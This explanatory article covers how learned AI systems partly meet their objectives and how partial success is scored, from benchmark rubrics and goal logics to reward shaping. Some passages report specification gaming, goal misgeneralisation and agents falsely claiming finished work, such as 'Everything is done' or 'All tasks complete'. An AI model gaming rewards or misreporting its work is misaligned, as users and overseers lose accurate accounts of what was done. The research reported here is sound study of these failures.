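# How learned AI systems meet their objectives in part, and how degrees of success are measured

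## What does it mean to meet an objective in part?

Partial attainment means that a system meets its objective to some degree but not fully. For example, a spam filter may catch most junk mail but let some through, or a software assistant may finish nine parts of a ten-part job. Systems that learn their behaviour from data usually meet their objectives only in part. Partial attainment is awkward to describe because "partly successful" can mean several different things, and the objective in question may be the designer's, the training procedure's, or one that merely fits what the system ended up doing.

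### Training, policies and agents

A trained system gets its behaviour from a learning procedure, whereas conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote. The trained system uses a statistical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little until the model does well on some measure. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction for policymakers, describe that measure as a mathematical expression of how good the model is at reaching an objective that a person has specified. A measure that training lowers, such as an error rate, is called a loss, and one that training raises is called a reward. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give simple examples of learning from each kind of signal. A spam filter learns from emails that people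 have labelled as spam or not spam. A robot arm learns to grasp objects by trial and error, using the rewards it receives for its attempts.

Training produces a policy, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a mapping from inputs to a probability distribution over actions. For the robot arm, the input might be a camera image and the action a movement. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the input is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Because the policy gives probabilities for actions, the same system can do a job properly once and fail at it the next time, even if nothing has changed.

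An agent is a system that acts over many steps, using tools, changing files or databases, and adjusting to the results. Many current agents are language models inside a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines terms for testing agents. A task sets out what the agent has to work with and what counts as success, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader scores some aspect of the trial and may contain several checks. A benchmark is a standard collection of tasks that lets researchers compare systems on the same work.

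The criteria can be very detailed. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 110 office tasks. In one task, the agent must research the history of video games and make a seven-slide presentation for seventh-grade pupils. The benchmark divides this task into four milestones containing 22 checks, such as whether the topic is in large, bold, dark-orange type, whether the citation is in the lower left, and whether the bullet points come from the cited source. Ordinary code evaluates some of these checks, and a language model evaluates others, such as whether a picture suits the theme.

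### Intended, training and learned objectives

A claim that a system met "its objective" is incomplete unless it specifies which objective and whose it is. The intended objective is what the designer or user wants the system to achieve. The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The learned objective is the aim, if any, that best describes what the trained system pursues.

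Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in a new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. A learning algorithm can't use that goal directly, so the designer writes a proxy, an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. This proxy is the training objective, and it is typically imperfect. Rudner and Toner also describe a boat-racing video game in which the proxy was points. The best way to earn points turned out to be looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, so the boat did very well on the training objective without finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, call this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective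 without achieving the intended outcome.

The learned objective can also differ from the training objective, even when the reward contains no mistake. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the agent learns to head for red things and is then tested on mazes where half have red doors and half have blue doors and a red object that is not a door. The agent reaches something red in every maze and a door in half of them. It fully meets its learned objective and half meets the intended one, which here is also the training objective.

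*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment with the video game CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agents still cleared the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the terms of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the capability for solving levels generalised, but the goal of collecting coins did not.

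The definition of a learned objective includes the words "if any" because a learned system may not have one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which is designed to keep water in a bottle but does not pursue any goal. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it internally searches through options for those that score well on some goal represented inside it. Whether a neural network does this depends on its internal workings, and its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, states that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced systems have.

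So it is safer to treat a learned objective as a description of behaviour. The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission explains it, is compatible with this. A system may have explicit objectives, which the developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward, and implicit ones, which an observer deduces from its behaviour or underlying assumptions. Either can differ from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind.

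*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even the behavioural reading is too strong, because nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is, and a measurement indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The maze partly supports this, because two different goals fit the agent's behaviour equally well as long as every door is red. But blue doors would distinguish them, so a learned objective is at least a hypothesis that new situations can refute. The objection is weaker against judgements about the intended objective, where someone can write down the success criteria before the system starts work.

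### Three forms of partial attainment

The most visible way agents fall short on long jobs is by meeting some criteria and missing others. In Gill and colleagues' tests, the strongest agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3% of tasks, yet it scored between about 35% and 70% on three measures of partial success. Pass/fail scoring hides that difference. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compares an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks in a two-hour job with one that completes a single subtask; pass/fail scoring counts both as failures. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, abandoned its predecessor's pass/fail scoring for this reason and now averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. There are several ways to turn a set of met and unmet criteria into a number, and they give different results.

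Other objectives are measured by a quantity, such as points, rather than by a list of requirements. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues put agents in a simple grid world where collecting an apple earns one point and colliding with a monster loses one. Shields protect against monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, and another on episodes of 200 steps, by the end of which the agents have often destroyed all the monsters. When both were run for 200 steps, the agent trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the other. It therefore scored lower, though the objective didn't require it to collect any particular apple.

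An agent can also succeed completely, but only on some attempts. Agents vary from run to run, and Anthropic notes that one agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Each trial may be a complete success or a complete failure, so the shortfall appears only across many trials. Someone summarizing the results carelessly would confuse this with meeting half the criteria on every attempt. For example, they would say an agent does half the job whether it books a whole return trip on every other attempt or always books the flight out and never the flight home, though these are different problems.

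A single system can show all these shortfalls at once, and the boundaries between them depend partly on the grader. On one benchmark that Anthropic examined, the reference answer was 96.124991…, and the grader marked 96.12 as wrong. This rigid check turned an error of about 0.005 on a continuous scale into a failed criterion. Any threshold on a continuous quantity can do the same, though some thresholds are easier to justify than others.

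### When a system is still functioning

A system that performs poorly on an objective is suboptimal rather than broken if its behaviour is still organised toward that objective and does better than a baseline that ignores it. A poor result counts as partial attainment only when both conditions hold.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why the test has to specify the objective. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. During training it could watch an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so it failed by any standard. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot, navigating the obstacles well but collecting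 repeated penalties. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent did worse on the intended objective than a baseline that made no attempt at it, even though it was very good at following its partner. Shah and colleagues find this failure more worrying, since a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that can't act coherently.

The usual baseline is an agent that picks its actions at random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses a scale on which zero is random action, one is full use of the system's capabilities, and negative values are worse than random. But random actions would accomplish almost nothing in office work, so beating that baseline there shows very little, and an agent that does nothing can sometimes score higher. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*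 found that τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, counts empty responses as successes. On a benchmark with that flaw, a score above zero isn't evidence that a system works until someone has run a do-nothing agent through the same graders.

Beating the baseline is also not enough, because an agent can make real progress and then stop working coherently. Khanal and colleagues use the word "meltdown" for the point at which an agent passes from coherent, if mistaken, work to repeating the same tool calls, contradicting its earlier observations or inventing the output of its tools. The subtasks it finished beforehand still count, so its total may look respectable even though it has stopped functioning. To detect a meltdown, they track the entropy of the agent's tool use over a window of five steps. Entropy is high when the calls are spread over many tools, and a sudden jump above a set threshold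 marks the onset. The method misses an agent that keeps calling a single tool, because its entropy is zero.

### A running example: ten invoices

A made-up example helps to compare ways of measuring partial success. A company asks an agent to enter ten invoices in the accounts and then write a summary report. Each invoice has three checks: the right supplier, the right amount, and filing in the right folder. The report has six checks: it must cover the right period, go to the right person, follow the company's layout, and correctly state the number of invoices, the total for each supplier and the grand total.

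The agent processes eight invoices without error. On the ninth, it enters the right supplier and files the document properly but types the amount as 1,540 instead of 1,450. It never opens the tenth. The report passes the checks on period, recipient and layout but fails the three on figures, because its figures include the wrong amount and omit the tenth invoice. In its closing message, the agent writes, "Everything is done."

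This agent is clearly still functioning. An agent that ignored the task would not have entered eight invoices correctly. The errors look like bookkeeping lapses rather than signs that it was pursuing another goal, though one run is not enough to rule that out. How well it did is harder to say and depends on the scoring rule.

The closing message is the most realistic part of the story. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave file-review jobs to agents built on twelve models. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading response: 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review, and the others did not disclose the gap. The jobs were feasible and the files fitted within each model's memory,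 so length alone does not explain the omissions. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, uses the term "false finish" for cases where an agent completes most of a task, judges itself done and stops with plenty of time left. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database job in which the agent announced "All tasks complete" although its code skipped the required indexes for some tables.

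None of this requires judging whether the agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues leave intent aside and compare what the final response reports with the record of the run. The invoice checks are narrower still, covering only the accounts, the folders and the report. Anthropic's guide also distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. In its example, a booking agent ends by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only outcomes will detect the unopened invoice, but it will give the same score whether or not the agent admitted leaving it unopened.

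## How can a goal be defined so that it is satisfied by degrees?

Programmers who give an agent explicit goals usually write each one as a logical formula. The agent treats the goal as achieved once it believes that the formula is true (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012, *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*). For a single invoice in the running example, the formula would be "the supplier is right, and the amount is right, and the document is in the right folder". Because "and" requires every part to hold, the formula is false for the ninth invoice, which has a mistyped amount, and also for the tenth, which the agent never opened.

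A true-or-false verdict, like pass/fail scoring of tasks, doesn't show how many parts of a goal hold. Zhou and Zhang (2014) point out in *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment* that neither x nor z is enough to prove "x and y". Classical logic treats x and z alike, although x is half of the goal and z is irrelevant to it. The verdict also doesn't show how far off a failure was. An event that comes a moment after its deadline counts the same as one that never comes, as Donzé and Maler (2010) note in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

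Researchers in logic, agent programming, software engineering, control and clinical evaluation have all tried to define goals that can be satisfied by degrees, but what the degrees mean differs quite a lot from one approach to another.

### Parts of a formula

Zhou and Zhang use logic to define partial entailment. Classically, P entails Q if Q is true whenever P is. P partially entails Q if, whenever P is true, some part of Q is true. Their example is a student, Laura, who wants top marks in both mathematics and physics and would rather get one than neither.

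In the simplest case, P and Q are both lists of basic facts joined by "and", and each fact is either asserted or denied. There are three strengths:

- P *weakly partially entails* Q if the two lists share at least one fact.
- P *partially entails* Q if, in addition, P contradicts nothing in Q.
- P *strongly partially entails* Q if P is a non-empty part of Q and contains nothing else.

Suppose the goal is "x and y". Then x alone meets all three definitions. "x and z" meets the first two but not the third, because z is irrelevant to the goal. "x and not y" meets only the weakest, because it achieves x but rules out y.

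The ninth invoice is a case of this last kind because its amount is wrong rather than missing. If the agent had left the amount blank and still open, the two finished parts would strongly partially entail the goal. The count of passed checks is two out of three in both cases, so unlike partial entailment, it doesn't distinguish unfinished work from incorrect work.

For formulas containing "or", Zhou and Zhang use prime implicants, the smallest sets of facts that make a formula true. The formula "x or y" has two: x alone and y alone. P partially entails Q if every prime implicant of P makes part of some prime implicant of Q true. So "x or z" does not partially entail "x and y", because z might be the only part that is true. With the background knowledge that z implies x, however, z does partly satisfy "x and y".

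Partial entailment breaks many familiar rules of inference. For example, x partially entails "x and z", and "x and z" partially entails z, but x does not partially entail z. Only the strong version allows such chains. A bigger problem for measurement is that partial entailment either holds or doesn't, so it can identify a partial success but not measure its degree. One correct fact out of nine strongly partially entails the full list, and so do eight out of nine.

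### Progress toward completion

In Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's framework, the designer gives each goal a progress metric and a completion value. The metric is an ordered set of values, such as the number of forest tracks searched or people brought to safety, and a function assigns one of these values to each state of the world. The goal is unachieved at the metric's lowest value, achieved at or above the completion value, and partially achieved in between. If the values are numbers, dividing the current value by the completion value gives a percentage complete. The ordinary logical goal is a special case whose metric has only two values, false and true.

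The completion value is a minimum, so an agent can exceed it. For example, rescuers who expect to find six people in a forest may find five and then two more together, for a total of seven. Another function estimates the highest value the agent could reach with its current resources. If that estimate is below the completion value, it indicates that the agent can't finish the job as defined. The agent can then lower the target, find more resources or hand over part of the job. Deliberately settling for a result that is good enough is called satisficing.

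One of their examples shows how much a score depends on the metric. Chemicals have leaked from a plant, and a police team has to block the three roads leading to it. The official metric gives 20 points if all three roadblocks are up and each has at least one officer, 10 if all are up but some are unguarded, and 0 otherwise. A second metric gives 5 points for each roadblock. When two of the three are up, the team scores 0 on the first metric and 10 on the second. Both scores are reasonable, since people can still drive into the danger area by the third road, but the team has already done part of the work.

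For a goal made of subgoals, van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith suggest defaulting to the mean of the subgoals' percentages if all of them are necessary, and to the maximum if any one is enough. Benchmark rubrics often average in the same way. But averaging is only appropriate if each subgoal is worth something without the others, which is not the case under the police metric. The framework can represent either view but can't determine which is right, so the designer has to know.

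### Probability across many cases

Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) are suspicious of degrees that someone simply assigns. In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, they discuss a common practice in software projects, where engineers give each subgoal a score and a weight, then take the weighted average. They ask what it would mean to satisfy a goal called "fast intervention" to degree 0.7. The number doesn't correspond to anything measurable, so nobody can check it even after the system is running. This objection applies to the police team's 0, 10 and 20, but not to a metric that counts tracks searched.

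Their alternative uses a quality variable and an objective function. A quality variable is a measurable quantity that varies from case to case. An objective function is a quantity calculated from it that the designer wants to maximize or minimize. In their main example, the London Ambulance Service has to get an ambulance to every urgent incident within 14 minutes. The quality variable is the response time, taken over all reported incidents. One objective function is the probability that the response time is at most 14 minutes, with a target of 95%, and another is the probability that it is at most 8 minutes, with a target of 50%. The degree of satisfaction therefore applies to the service as a whole, while each ambulance still either arrives in time or doesn't.

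To predict these probabilities for a system that doesn't exist yet, Letier and van Lamsweerde break the quality variable into pieces. Response time is the time taken to mobilise an ambulance, plus the expected travel time, plus any delay on the way. Engineers estimate a probability distribution for each piece and combine them. If two delays are independent, the probability density of their total at x minutes comes from adding up every way of splitting x between them:

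p(x) = ∫₀ˣ p₁(i) · p₂(x − i) di

Using plausible but fictitious estimates, they compared three designs:

| Design | Within 8 minutes | Within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based system | 30% | 84% |
| Automated call-taking and allocation | 47% | 93% |
| Automated mobilisation as well | 52% | 95% |

The third design just meets both targets, but its figures fell to 45% and 90% when Letier and van Lamsweerde assumed higher rates of mobilisation failures and of errors about which ambulances were free. They present such numbers as a way to compare designs early on, not as forecasts.

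The independence assumption also needs checking, and in one case the check revealed a flaw in the design of a mine's water pump. A single sensor both started the pump and triggered the alarm meant to warn miners if the pump failed, so one broken sensor would have disabled both protections.

Probabilities are easier to test than weights, but someone still has to choose the objective function. For the ambulances, the designers could have minimised the average response time instead, which can favour a different system.

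### Margins on changing quantities

The share of ambulances arriving within 14 minutes doesn't show whether the late ones missed by seconds or by an hour. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can record this for a single run. Donzé and Maler build on Fainekos and Pappas, who proposed a many-valued reading of a related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Each requirement gets a number called its robustness, computed from the inside out:

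- For a threshold such as "x is above 3", the robustness is the margin, x − 3.
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the minimum of the parts.
- For "or", take the maximum of the parts.
- For "always", take the minimum over the time interval.
- For "eventually", take the maximum over the time interval.

Suppose x takes the values 5, 4 and 3.5. Its margins above a threshold of 3 are 2, 1 and 0.5. "x is always above 3" has robustness 0.5, the smallest margin, and "x is eventually above 3" has robustness 2, the largest. The threshold comes from *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), and *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) still uses these rules.

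A positive robustness means that the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative one means that it violates it. The size of the number is how much the margins can change without changing that result. If the robustness is 0.5, any other run whose margins differ by less than 0.5 at every moment also satisfies the requirement. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives an example with two robot movements. One has a robustness of 0.1, and the other has −0.05 because it enters a region that the robot should avoid, though a small correction would fix it.

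Taking the minimum ignores every moment except the worst. If the first two readings in the example rose from 5 and 4 to 50 and 40, the robustness of "always" would still be 0.5. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) proposes an average instead. An "and" can also join quantities in different units, such as 2 metres and 5 degrees, which need a common scale before anyone can say which is smaller.

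Donzé and Maler also point out that robustness can miss differences in timing. Suppose x has to be positive at some point in an interval. One signal is positive for most of the interval, another spikes briefly, and a third becomes positive just before the deadline. If all three reach the same peak, they have the same robustness, even though a slight delay would make the third fail. Donzé and Maler therefore add time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

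### Remaining effort

Someone who has to finish the job may care less about how far the goal is from being satisfied than about how much effort it would take to satisfy it. *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models* (Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos, 2024) defines a metric for this effort called Effort-to-Satisfaction. Given a goal and the subgoals already satisfied, an algorithm lists every set of further subgoals that would complete the goal. The metric is the effort required by the set that takes the least effort, and it is zero when the goal is fully satisfied.

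Here is their worked example in slightly more concrete terms. A team can reach a goal by either of two routes. The first requires four roadblocks, and one is already up. The second requires two conditions to hold together at time 1, 2 or 3, and one of them will hold at time 3 anyway. Every missing item costs one unit of effort. The first route needs three more units. The second needs two units at time 1 or time 2, but only one at time 3. The remaining effort is therefore one unit. (The paper prints two, but its own list includes the one-unit option.)

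A manager can compare goals that have no shared unit, such as the length of a road and the brightness of its street lamps, by the effort each still needs. Cossentino and colleagues state that this metric is for developers rather than users. For example, if ambulances arrive on time in 70% of cases, a patient cares about the 70%, while the manager wants to know how many more ambulances to buy.

Cossentino and colleagues tried the metric in a simulated forest fire, where an emergency manager could secure a neighbourhood with either sirens or roadblocks. Sirens switch on at once, so at first they left less work to do and looked like the better choice. Then the fire damaged some of them, and the remaining effort rose. The metric could not predict this, a limitation that Cossentino and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed the effort values, setting 100 units for achieving any basic goal and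 0.1 per time step for maintaining one. Letier and van Lamsweerde's question about where such numbers come from applies here too, although a project can at least record hours and costs afterwards.

### Attainment relative to expectation

Goal attainment scaling measures a result against what someone expected, whereas the methods above all measure it against the goal itself. Kiresuk and Sherman (1968) introduced the method in *Goal Attainment Scaling* to evaluate mental health services in Minneapolis. Patients there had such different problems that a standard set of tests measured many of them on things irrelevant to their treatment. Clinicians complained, "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", referring to a personality test.

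Before treatment, a clinician or committee chooses goals for each patient and writes a scale for each goal. Level 0 is the outcome they think most likely, −2 is the least favourable and +2 is the most favourable. At least two levels need descriptions precise enough for a stranger to judge whether the patient is above or below them. One sample scale measures a patient's dependence on their mother, from doing nothing without her approval to establishing an independent way of life. After a fixed period, such as a year, a follow-up worker who had no part in the treatment finds the patient's level on each scale.

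Kiresuk and Sherman combine the levels into one number, the T-score. Let xᵢ be the level reached on goal i and wᵢ the weight of that goal. If the scales are realistic, each xᵢ has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ then also has an expected value of 0, and its variance depends on how strongly the goals rise and fall together. Writing ρ for their typical correlation, the variance is (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)². Dividing the sum by the square root of this variance, multiplying by 10 and adding 50 gives a score with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

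T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)²]

Kiresuk and Sherman suggest assuming ρ is 0.3. For three goals with a weight of 1 each and levels of 0, −1 and −2, the levels add up to −3. The sum of the squared weights is 3, and the square of their sum is 9, so the variance is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8. Its square root is about 2.19. The score is 50 − 30/2.19, or about 36.3, which is roughly 1.4 standard deviations below expectation.

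Three goals that all ended at −1 would also score 36.3, because with equal weights the score depends only on the total. A single goal at −1 scores 40 under the simpler formula 50 + 10x, which McGarrigle and Rockwood (2020) use in *The responsiveness of goal attainment scaling using just one goal*. The score for three goals is lower because falling short on several loosely related goals is more unusual than falling short on one.

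A T-score of 50 means that the result was as expected, not that the goals were half met. *Auditory stimulation improves motor function and caretaker burden in children*, a trial in children with cerebral palsy, also reports a percentage based on the same levels. In its example, one goal rises from −2 to +1 and another from −2 to +2, which is seven of eight possible steps, or 87.5%. If the two goals are weighted equally, the T-score for those final levels is about 69.

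The zero point is a prediction, so predicting poor outcomes can make any treatment look good. Kiresuk and Sherman answer that random assignment keeps comparisons between treatments fair, but they advise caution in comparing scores across programmes. For example, McGarrigle and Rockwood's two trials used different starting levels. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug set each patient's starting level at 0, so a patient who didn't change scored 50. A trial of specialist care for frail older people set nearly all starting levels at −1. Its treated group improved greatly on goals concerned with outcomes, from 35.8 to 48.1, but still ended below the 50 that an unchanged patient scored in the drug trial.

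### Two nights, two rankings

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ. An ambulance service has to reach every call within 14 minutes, and it gets three calls a night. On Monday it takes 10, 12 and 30 minutes. On Tuesday it takes 15 minutes each time. For goal attainment scaling, the service scores a time of 8 minutes or less as +2, up to 11 as +1, up to 14 as 0 (the expected level), up to 20 as −1 and anything slower as −2.

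| Measure | Monday | Tuesday | Better night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls reached in time | 67% | 0% | Monday |
| Average response time | 17.3 min | 15 min | Tuesday |
| Robustness of "every call within 14 minutes" | −16 min | −1 min | Tuesday |
| Goal attainment T-score | 45.4 | 36.3 | Monday |

The 67% can be read as the fraction of Monday's work that was done, or as a probability in Letier and van Lamsweerde's sense. As a probability, it would be an estimate of how often the service arrives in time, and three calls are very little evidence for that. Either night can also score better under their method, depending on whether the objective function is the on-time rate or the average.

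Either day could also take less work to fix, depending on what caused the delays, which can't be determined from the response times alone. If Tuesday's extra minute came from a form that dispatchers could skip, Tuesday is nearly fixed, whereas fixing Monday's 30-minute call might require another ambulance. If Monday's delay came from a flat radio battery and Tuesday's from a station built too far away, Monday is much easier to fix.

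## Why does training leave systems short of their objectives?

Two trained systems with the same score may need different fixes. For example, a program that misreads 10% of invoice amounts may be too simple for the job, may have learned from too few invoices, or may not have been trained for long enough.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate these causes for systems that learn from examples. They write E(f) for the expected error of a prediction rule f, meaning its average loss over all the cases it could meet, and they compare four rules:

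- f* is the best possible rule.
- f*_F is the best rule in the family F that the designer chose, such as all the parameter settings of one neural network.
- fₙ is the rule in that family with the lowest error on the n training examples.
- f̃ₙ is the rule that training returns, which may stop short of fₙ.

The excess error, averaged over the random choice of training examples, is then a sum of three gaps:

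E(f̃ₙ) − E(f*) = [E(f*_F) − E(f*)] + [E(fₙ) − E(f*_F)] + [E(f̃ₙ) − E(fₙ)]

In order, these are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

Suppose the best possible invoice reader gets 2% of amounts wrong, because some invoices are illegible. The best rule in the chosen family gets 4% wrong. The rule that best fits the training invoices gets 9% of new invoices wrong, and the rule that training returns gets 10% wrong. The excess error is 8 percentage points, of which 2 come from approximation, 5 from estimation and 1 from optimisation. Finishing the optimisation would remove only 1 point of error, so the company should collect more invoices.

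A larger family of rules lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, because more rules can fit the training examples by chance. More examples lower the estimation error, and more thorough optimisation lowers the optimisation error. All three changes take more computing time, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing time has to balance them.

When computing time is limited, less accurate optimisation can be the right choice. Bottou and Bousquet compare four training algorithms and find that the stochastic ones, which update the parameters after each randomly chosen example, are the worst at minimising the training error. But for a given amount of computing time they do best on new cases, because they can process more examples and don't need to optimise accurately. The proofs cover only fairly simple models that are linear in their parameters.

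A system with no excess error would do as well as possible on its training objective, but that objective may be a poor proxy for the intended one.

### Rewards that never arrive

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from the results of its own attempts, so a weak policy also collects poor training data. The system has to explore by trying actions whose value it doesn't yet know. If the reward is sparse, arriving only when a whole task succeeds, the system may never achieve a success to learn from.

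Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how rare a success can be before training fails to reinforce it. They trained language models to produce a film quotation and rewarded only the exact words. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

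Clay and colleagues also tried a dense reward, which gives feedback on partial successes. It scored each output by its edit distance from the quotation, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They conclude that a dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. However, a correct dense reward can be difficult to design for tasks such as programming, because the distance to a working program is much harder to measure than the distance to a known sentence.

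The problem is especially clear in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group fails and earns 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With G attempts per group and a success probability of p, this happens in a share (1 − p)^G of groups. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that with eight attempts per group, the model learns nothing from 66% of groups when p is 5%, and from 92% when p is 1%. Success rates this low are common on long tasks, where errors compound. Even when one of the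 eight attempts succeeds, the seven failures all get the same negative advantage, whether they nearly finished or did nothing.

### Stalling on a mediocre result

Partial credit would give those failures different scores, but it can also create local optima, which are policies that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. Training can stall even near a policy that isn't strictly a local optimum, if improvement from there is extremely slow.

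Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this can happen in policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose the best output earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the model starts by producing the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.08 − 0.89 = −0.80. Each output's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best output's score therefore grows at 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and the mediocre output's at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. Soon the model produces the mediocre output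 nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best output's score grows very slowly, because its advantage is only about 0.2 and its probability has become tiny.

If the mediocre output instead earns −1, like the other failures, the average starts at −0.98. Only the best output scores above that average, so training moves directly toward the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to the mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simple model with exact gradients and outputs that share no features. When the mediocre and best outputs are similar, learning one can help the model learn the other, and the delay may disappear.

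### The partial-credit trap

Training with unlimited time and perfect exploration would eventually get past a stall like this, but it would still produce the wrong plan if the reward ranked that plan first.

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. The safe plan always completes part of the job and earns 0.6. The ambitious plan has a 0.4 probability of completing the whole job and earning 1, and otherwise earns 0.2.

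| Plan | Average partial credit | Average all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ambitious | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.40 |

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe plan that always completes half of a job and an ambitious plan that either completes all of it or achieves nothing. If the reward gives partial credit in proportion to the work completed, the safe plan earns more on average whenever the ambitious plan's chance of success is below 50%. In that case, an agent trained on partial credit learns to choose the safe plan and never finishes the job. An all-or-nothing reward favours the ambitious plan because the safe plan earns nothing.

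Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended objective. A company entering invoices can use six correct entries out of ten, and might reasonably prefer a dependable 0.6. But the safe plan is worthless for repairing a payment system that works only once every part is fixed. The all-or-nothing reward ranks the plans correctly in that case, though it again gives no guidance to an agent that hasn't yet had any success.

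### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

Developers would like to reward progress without changing which plan is best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea of shaping to Skinner, who in 1938 built up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a condition under which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged. (The course notes credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

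The designer assigns each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. Moving from state s to the next state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The discounted total is

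γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(starting state). That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. In the example of the two plans, with γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the safe plan earns 0.6 for its progress and loses 0.6 when the attempt ends. The ambitious plan's partial credit cancels too, so it keeps the 0.4 to 0 advantage it had under the all-or-nothing reward.

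Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping is the only kind guaranteed to be safe when the designer assumes nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics. They add that the zero-potential rule also applies when training cuts an attempt off after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to overlook.

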